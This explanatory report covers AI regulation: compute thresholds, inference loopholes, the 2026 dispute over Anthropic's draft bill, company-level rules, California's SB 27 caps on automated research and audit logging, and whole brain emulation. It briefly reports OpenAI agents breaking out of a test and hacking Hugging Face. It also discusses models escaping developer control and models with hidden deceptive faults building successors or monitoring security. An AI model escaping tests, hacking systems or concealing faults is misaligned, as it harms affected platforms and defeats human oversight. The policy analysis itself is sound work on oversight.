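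One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that the far smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed in 2024. The developers trained Falcon on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama used about a fifth of the computation and came out only seven months later. Falcon was not an especially efficient model even for its time, so the pair exaggerates how fast compute becomes a less reliable measure of capability. Even so, ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order of capability.

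Hooker suggests that if governments keep thresholds, they should make them relative, for instance by covering the top few per cent of models each year, and combine compute with other measures of risk. A relative threshold wouldn't go out of date, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors did. Once a dangerous ability became common, the threshold would also miss many of the models that had it.

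Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a filter can rank models imperfectly as long as it catches the dangerous ones and leaves out most of the rest, since a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold only has to pay for some tests. This works only if the dangerous models are above the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test a model below it.

The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold in 2025 even though the US government's testing centre had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Weak defences against hijacking don't make a model more capable, so the example supports Hooker's point about risk more than it challenges compute as a guide to ability.

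### Rules built for pre-training

In early 2025, when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, Caputo warned that if progress now came from reasoning models, laws built around pre-training would become less effective just as new risks appeared. In that case, more companies might reach the frontier by more varied methods, and regulators could no longer rely on knowing which companies led.

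The European threshold covers the "cumulative" computation used for training. Caputo also worried that lawyers would have to stretch this phrase quite far to include reasoning models, but Recital 111 of the AI Act makes the stretch smaller than Caputo suggested. It includes any computation meant to improve a model before deployment, and mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which California's law mentions explicitly, also fits that description. Regulators can therefore count the later stages of training under both laws.

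Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after release. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, compared three sets of rules and found that all three ignore this computation, known as inference, when deciding which models to cover. The sample is thin, covering only the AI Act, the American executive order that Trump had already revoked, and a British code that isn't law. But the finding also holds for SB 53, whose definition counts only the computation used to train and later modify the model.

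The omission matters because a developer can use less computation in training and more when the model runs. Ansari gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers at once, but might need only 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. The model would then fall below every threshold. Ansari takes this from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who also list three ways to stay under a threshold during training: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, and enlarging a model that is already trained.

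Extra inference is less of a loophole for a model already above the regulatory threshold, because testers can run it with as much inference as an attacker could. It is also expensive at scale, since a developer pays for training once but pays for long reasoning on every query. A company with hundreds of millions of customers therefore has good reason to train more and use less inference, though this doesn't apply to someone who needs only one answer to a dangerous question.

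A regulator could try to monitor inference directly. For example, cloud companies could check who their large customers are or record unusual use. Ansari rates 20 such methods and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But the ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of modest skill, and none of the methods was adequate against a capable state running its own models. Monitoring individual questions also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but aren't enough on their own.

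The unit of computation is not entirely fixed, because chips can multiply numbers stored with 16 bits or, much faster, with 8 bits, and each multiplication counts as one operation either way. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can do over four times as many operations in the same time on the same chips, and will cross a legal threshold sooner.

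### The dispute over 10^25

These arguments became a political dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supported SB 53 and its 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but since June it had recommended 10^25 for large developers. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the bill represents the proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June.

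The test for blocking a model under this draft has nothing to do with compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
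- The Commerce Department persuades a federal court.

No other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Many advocates of AI safety thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was already before Congress, and argues that the draft might make it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Hashim also objects, as Stanciuc reports, that evaluators would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

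Anthropic agreed to rewrite a different part of the draft, about which state laws the draft would override. This left the strict test for blocking a model in place. The test makes some sense while the company can still switch the model off. But if the weights are about to become public, blocking the model only once the danger is imminent could be too late.

After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was far too low. Sacks pointed out that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Smaller firms would have to bear costs designed for the leaders, who could absorb them more easily and would gain an advantage.

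On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied with figures that companies normally keep secret. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish argued that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms. A law with a 10^26 threshold could therefore miss very capable models. BackslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, so Anthropic hadn't left out the part that was growing fastest.

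Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers. McCandlish spoke of "most" of the models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Fable and Mythos, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also has no access to its competitors' figures and believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, another company's best model may well have taken 10^27 FLOP while an equally good Claude model took a fraction of that. This is awkward for a compute threshold, because it would regulate only the less efficient company.

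Algorithmic progress also makes Sacks's hundredfold gap less reassuring. At the rates used above, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today will take 10^25 in 2.6 to 4.2 years, so a threshold that looks far too low for 2026 models could be about right for 2029 models.

The concern about small developers is stronger, but it is an objection to using compute alone. Anthropic's recommendation applies to large developers, and a test of company size can exempt a startup that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP. In 2025, a California State Assembly committee added such a test, based on revenue, to SB 53 to avoid overburdening startups. Sacks's objection would be stronger if Congress adopted the lower threshold and dropped the size test.

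Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it is well funded and can afford compliance better than most of its rivals. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient models are the ones that fall below the current one. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it while the other companies keep their computation totals secret.

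McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold for a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. But the law also defines critical safety incidents narrowly. For instance, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. So a lower compute threshold might not have been enough to make the attack reportable.

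McCandlish's disclosure also exposed a practical problem with these laws. Only the company training a system can easily measure the compute used. Until December, outsiders had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used, even though they could base their estimates on large data centres, published prices and years of experience. A regulator can get the true figure by requiring companies to report it and checking their records. But if the law requires reports only from companies above the threshold, nobody checks the ones that say they are below it.

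### Measuring loss instead

On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Anthropic published another measure of its models, its record of pre-training loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. He was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's record in November. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

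Compute thresholds become outdated mainly because better algorithms reach the same loss with less computation. A limit on loss still covers a model that reaches it with a tenth of the computation. Developers can also use scaling laws to estimate a model's loss before training it.

But pre-training loss, as Kaplan points out, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A compute threshold could at least include the computation used for reinforcement learning. Loss is also harder to write into law, because it depends on which text the developer tests the model on. For now, Pachocki's limits would be voluntary, and the companies would do their own measuring.

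### Caps on computation

The thresholds discussed so far let developers train larger models if they accept the duties. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to forbid the largest models outright. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP on training any model and 10^20 FLOP/s on running one. He aims to prevent anyone from building AI that is general, highly capable and autonomous all at once, while still allowing useful tools.

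The second limit means that Aguirre's plan, unlike the current laws, covers inference. It would allow a single system to use the equivalent of up to 100,000 chips running at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each.

A cap becomes outdated just as a trigger does, but the consequences are more serious because the cap is meant to be the final barrier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in five years a developer using 10^27 FLOP could build a system that would take 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP today. Regulators would have to lower the cap almost every year to hold capability constant. McCandlish's figures suggest that the cap was also high to begin with. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, a developer could multiply their training compute by ten and remain within Aguirre's limit.

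BackslashN saw the figures as bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because it assumes inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If less computation is enough, smaller clusters become dangerous too, and inspectors would have many more to find.

According to Nesov, whether regulators can find the most capable systems this way depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Inspectors would then still be looking for a large project, at least for a while.

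The number of chips a developer needs depends on the threshold. Finishing a run in 116 days takes 100,000 of these chips for 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 for 10^26 and 1,000 for 10^25. It would be hard to hide 100,000 chips and their power supply, but 1,000 would fit easily into an ordinary data centre among other customers' machines. Developers have shown that they can train a model across several distant sites, though the published examples are much smaller than frontier models and the slow connections between sites waste some of the computation.

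## Should rules cover the developer and its internal research instead of the finished model?

Compute thresholds go out of date mainly because algorithms improve, and AI systems now help improve those algorithms. Developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, then use the findings to build the next model. If AI systems take over most of this work, a company may use its best model for internal research for months before selling it. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale would not cover those months, so some lawyers and legislators want to regulate the company and its research directly.

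### How AI research could feed on itself

A researcher looking for a better training method proposes a change, writes the code, trains a small model, reads the results and decides what to try next. An AI system that can do all of this can run day and night in thousands of copies. When it finds a better method, the developer uses that method to train a stronger model, which does the next round of research.

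Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how each round's gain compares with the one before. If the first round improves the model by one unit and each later round gains half as much as the one before, the gains (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) never add up to more than 2. If each round instead gains 1.2 times as much as the one before, the tenth round gains about five times as much as the first. Researchers call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion when it comes from better software alone, with no extra chips.

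The loop could die out because the easy discoveries come first. It could also run short of chips, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. A company with ten times as many AI researchers and the same number of chips can't run ten times as many experiments. But it can learn more from each experiment if its researchers get better at choosing which ones to run.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

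"Research taste" is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two abilities on eight new tasks, covering subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI system then wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. Human experts used the same system, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

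If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

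Models now match an expert's result much sooner than they used to, but the quality of their results at the end of the 40 hours has kept improving at the old pace, doubling about every 15 months since 2023.

The tasks also suited AI systems because each had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. Four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The strongest experts also measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored smaller improvements, which might be luck, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

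None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the human submissions did either. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for a person or a model to invent one.

Models seem to be weaker at choosing the problem, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Because the test scores proposals against published work, a good idea that nobody published would score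 badly. People also disagree about which research is worth doing. For a set of AI safety proposals, Anthropic estimated that human researchers agreed with the preferred choices in its benchmark 77% of the time.

### How soon the loop might close

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This raised the forecast chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress accelerate from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the three-month doubling continues and that models get better at choosing problems just as quickly.

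They also used an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop sustains itself if each extra point on an index of general AI capability increases research effort by about 17%. Reported productivity gains suggest an increase of only about 9%. With TasteVal's trend added, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range, as long as AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under more favourable assumptions, and it fails once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. A company that has automated most of its research could therefore still be well short of an explosion.

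People's own forecasts differ even more. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman AI researcher as May 2027, and the other authors' medians fall later that year. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. These milestones are not identical, but a law written for 2027 would look very different from one written for 2040.

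### What happens before release

A company can use a new model for research as soon as the model is good enough, and may prefer not to sell it yet. Serving customers would use chips that the research needs, and competitors could train their own models on the model's answers. If research speeds up, the company might finish the next model before anyone outside has used this one.

Much of current law would apply to internal research late or not at all. The EU AI Act excludes models that a company has so far used only for research, and California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a model is released. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it leaves the assessment to them.

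Automated research also makes it harder to say which models a compute threshold covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor that falls below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the law covers the successor because a covered model helped design it. They would also have to settle cases where people did half the work, or where the successor designs another model.

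### The argument for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers, with less emphasis on particular models or uses. They expect dangerous traits such as deceptiveness to arise in training, where customers are unlikely to notice them, so they think rules about use would come too late. Such rules would also require legislators to foresee what people will do with a technology that can do almost anything.

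Rules on use can also burden far more people. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the ad. HB 1709 was unusually broad, though, and a narrower law on use could avoid this problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no property of a model makes a good trigger for regulation. Training compute has the weaknesses already described. Dangerous abilities would be a more direct trigger, but experts disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them. A developer could also stay outside the law by not looking for them.

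Some risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government could use to build powerful models, or it might hire a saboteur. Two models can also be dangerous together, for example if a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons works with a weaker model that has it. Looking beyond individual models matters most when research is automated, because a model with hidden faults might help build its successor or monitor the company's security. A regulator who examined only the successor could miss the source of the problem.

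Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to change more slowly than their products. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A regulator can approve a drug once because it stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so American regulators supervise the bank itself.

One sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Legislators could count spending on computation alone, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

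A covered company might have to report regularly on new abilities in every model it is training, storing or using, even those it does not plan to release. Stricter versions could require a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or constant inspection like that at nuclear power stations. People can agree on which companies to cover even if they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

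### A small firm, a divided firm and a state laboratory

Suppose a firm of 40 people finds a method that lets it match the leading models for $30 million. Its spending would be far below the $1 billion trigger. At the chip prices used earlier, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European compute threshold but below the American one. The words "plans to spend" would bring the firm under the law once it raised enough money to scale up, but by then its first model would already exist.

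Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their proposal could miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. If such models spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan would want large investments in protecting critical infrastructure rather than strict rules on who may possess a model, which they think would threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading developers would need special rules. A small firm at the frontier is a harder case, because their approach assumes that only a few rich companies can reach it.

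A large company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tactics in banking and labour law, where they can treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be hard to hide because there are only a handful of firms at the frontier. A harder case is a frontier developer that lets an independent start-up use its models for research and then buys the results. Nobody owns both companies, so a test of common control would miss the arrangement.

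A government laboratory could meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, which covers any "individual or entity" that spends enough. But a law based on revenue would leave out a laboratory that sells nothing, and fines would do little to deter one that pays them with public money. California generally can't regulate a federal laboratory, and neither California nor the federal government can inspect a Chinese one without China's agreement. Domestic government laboratories need rules tied to their budgets and to government oversight, while foreign ones have to be covered by treaties.

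### Developer size in American law

SB 53 combines the two approaches by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold. Most of its duties apply only to a "large frontier developer". According to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), this means a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the test by splitting itself up. The California State Assembly reports that an earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million.

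If the concern is research, spending is a better test than revenue, because a revenue test misses companies that do automated research instead of selling products. A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and sells almost nothing would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause but wouldn't qualify as large under SB 53.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's method as trusting companies to design their own safety measures while the state checks their claims. A year after the law passed, they still list which companies it should cover among the choices that will shape its effect. They also say California will need to strengthen independent testing and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

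AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, is meant to fill some of these gaps. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would place independent evaluators inside the companies, lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in Congress on 23 July 2026. Its requirements would be tiered by developer size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). With tiers, Congress wouldn't have to set a single threshold between full regulation and none.

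*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The broader proposal, still a discussion draft, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

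### Stopping releases case by case

Other federal proposals would let the government hold back a particular model without restricting the company's research. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, adds that federal courts would have a role. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would also have required a court's agreement.

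A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley went further. It would have required developers to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request, and fined them $1 million a day for deploying a system before complying, according to Reason (2025). Ball called it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

Case-by-case holds let officials examine a finished model instead of guessing from a company's budget, and stop a small firm's model as well as a large firm's. They also suit open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse. But officials need time and expertise for each decision, and developers can't plan around a decision they can't predict. A hold also doesn't cover research that the model does before anyone proposes to release it. Congress could use both approaches, with company rules covering the months before release and a power to block releases as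 the last safeguard.

### California's attempt to slow research itself

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate internal research more directly than any of these laws or bills. State senator Josh Becker introduced it the same day AB 1 was introduced. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

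Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they have published a detailed list of its weaknesses. They say it applies to a "very large frontier developer", which has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending includes computation and staff pay. This definition is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, with a compute test added.

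From 1 April 2027, the bill would cap the percentage of computing power these developers could use for frontier research, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of such a cap. Before the cap, a company uses 66% of its computing power for research to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under the cap, the share for this research falls to 20% and the share for customers rises to 51%.

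But the company can keep buying chips. If its computing power grows by 3.75 times a year, the rate implied by the hardware and investment trends described earlier, 20% of the total will exceed the old 660,000 chips after about eleven months. A fixed percentage therefore delays research only once, and the state would have to keep lowering the percentage to slow research for longer.

SB 27 would also make developers wait before using a new model for research. For a set period after the model's weights last changed, the developer could train it further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer couldn't use the model to automate frontier research or to improve its own training methods. The length of this wait is also blank in the bill.

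The wait matters more as research gets faster. Three months adds little to a two-year cycle, but if automated researchers could produce a new generation of models every two months, the wait might stretch that cycle to as much as five months, though older models could keep working in the meantime. The cap, by contrast, has its main effect at the start. Lifland and colleagues like the combination for this reason and think, quite optimistically, that the bill might gain a year or so.

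From July 2027, California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the pace of AI development or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. The office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would also have to publish regular reports on their models' abilities, how they divide their computing power, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

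Another bill in the same package goes further and would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium needs a precise definition of the research it forbids, whereas a cap can still work if some research is misclassified.

### Cost, China and enforcement

The most obvious drawback of SB 27 is that better models would arrive later, as would any benefits to medicine or business. Companies would also lose some of the value of the chips they bought for research. They could earn money by using those chips to serve more customers, but only if enough customers would pay a profitable price.

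The bill's cap would apply only to companies spending over $1 billion, so it would slow the leaders and let smaller rivals catch up. Mowshowitz expects critics to say the bill favours big companies, as they often say of AI regulation, but that is a poor objection to such a cap. He also reports support from individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the commentator known as Roon had doubts about caps set as a fraction of computing power.

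Competition with China is a stronger objection. California can't cap research in Beijing, so a cap that delayed American developers by a year would erase any lead shorter than that. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. Rules for companies could also protect a lead by requiring better security for algorithms, since weak security is one of the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to address.

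These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lifland and colleagues see the bill mainly as a way to gain time for a more lasting slowdown, including an international one. If no agreement followed, the United States would have given up part of its lead in exchange for some extra safety research. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the next few generations of models are, and forecasters disagree about that.

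Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. Lifland and colleagues' main complaint about the drafting is that the cap and the wait apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with new models trained with just under that amount, which Lifland and colleagues think could already be better than the older, larger models the wait would allow.

How serious the loophole is depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the threefold to sixfold annual rates used earlier, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with 1.7 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but would still be behind one trained with 10^26. The loophole is therefore serious for efficient developers and smaller for the rest, unless algorithms are now improving faster than those estimates. Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption.

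They also worry about research done by outside start-ups, and about letting each developer choose how to count its operations, which would reward developers for picking the method that made their research share look smallest. The attorney general could seek fines for each violation and each day, up to $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue (the bill leaves the figure blank), whichever is greater. But independent checks of the companies' reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

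Dean and Larsen describe how those checks could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including the person or program that started it, the hardware, the time and the data involved. Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capability work, which makes models more capable, and other work. Jobs that did both would count as capability work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as other work, and an outside auditor would check them. The logs could also show whether a company had used a new model for research too early.

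Dean and Larsen don't think this basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 20% for research might be using 26%, almost a third more than it admitted. An error of that size would weaken a cap but not make it useless.

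California could require the logs and outside checks right away, before it decides how strict the cap should be. Lifland and colleagues regard the reports as a small part of the bill's effect. They may be undervaluing the reports, which would give the state regular evidence of how much research AI is doing, and a reason to tighten or relax the cap.

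## Could general-purpose AI be made by copying a human brain?

Whole brain emulation would copy a human brain in software, whereas scaling and automated research both produce machines that learn from data. Because the brain is already intelligent, a good enough copy would be AGI almost by definition.

Nobody is close to copying a human brain. Researchers have mapped all the neurons in a fruit fly's brain, but even optimistic experts don't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s, so it is very unlikely to be the first AGI. Brain emulation still matters to regulators because the research could give AI developers useful ideas long before it produces a working copy, and because laws based on training compute probably wouldn't cover an emulation.

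### Scan, translate, simulate

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford University. It has three steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into thin sections and image them under a microscope. Most of the workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), since the brain's thinnest fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
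2. Translate. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates what type each cell is and how strong each connection is. The result is a database of parts.
3. Simulate. A computer works out, moment by moment, how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, or it would have nothing to sense or control.

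Copying a brain is attractive because scientists wouldn't have to understand intelligence first. They would need to know what the brain's parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours. If software reproduces these accurately, it should think.

Brain emulation relies on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation: below some level of detail, the details stop mattering. For example, engineers can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations, without following the currents in its circuits. If the brain has no such level above that of atoms, emulation is probably impossible in practice. If it has one, the computing power required depends heavily on which level it is.

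| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Chips needed at 10^15 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Each neuron's signals | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10 million |
| Chemical concentrations in each part of a neuron | 10^25 | 10 billion |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 10^28 |

The 10^22 figure, for instance, assumes 10^15 small compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step, and 10,000 steps per second. Most participants expected the right level to lie between the second and fourth rows, a range that spans a factor of 10 million.

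A newer estimate is near the bottom of that range. The web version of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a human-scale model with fairly simple neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Maximilian Schons, who led the project, equates this to about 20,000 of today's AI chips, which would be idle much of the time while data moved between them.

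Researchers nearly have the hardware to run a human-scale brain model, but they lack the information needed to make it accurate. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 chips. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team had no map of a human brain's connections, so they guessed them from a coarse scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses.

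### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation from an emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

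They also set a minimum standard. To count as an emulation at all, a model must:

- include nearly all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate map of the connections between them
- distinguish different types of cell
- treat each neuron as at least a simple unit that adds up its inputs
- run on the timescale at which neurons fire

In the web version, a "whole brain" means at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, up from 90% of the neurons in the original report.

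A model can meet this standard and still be a bad copy. The standard also doesn't require connections to change with experience, so a model could meet it without being able to learn. Schons sets a stricter standard in his essay, which includes changes in wiring and the effects of hormones. No existing model meets all of his requirements. The stricter standard makes more sense for a route to AGI, since a copied person who could never form a new memory would be of little use as a worker.

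### How far the maps have got

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. Scientists published the first in 1986, for a worm with about 300 neurons. The next complete adult brain to be mapped was a female fruit fly's, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain, made with the Janelia research institute and others. It is the largest connectome so far, with 166,700 neurons according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

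Even this leaves out most of the body. In June 2026 another team mapped how the fly's nervous system connects to its body and found that local circuits control much of its behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. This is a problem for attempts to copy the brain alone.

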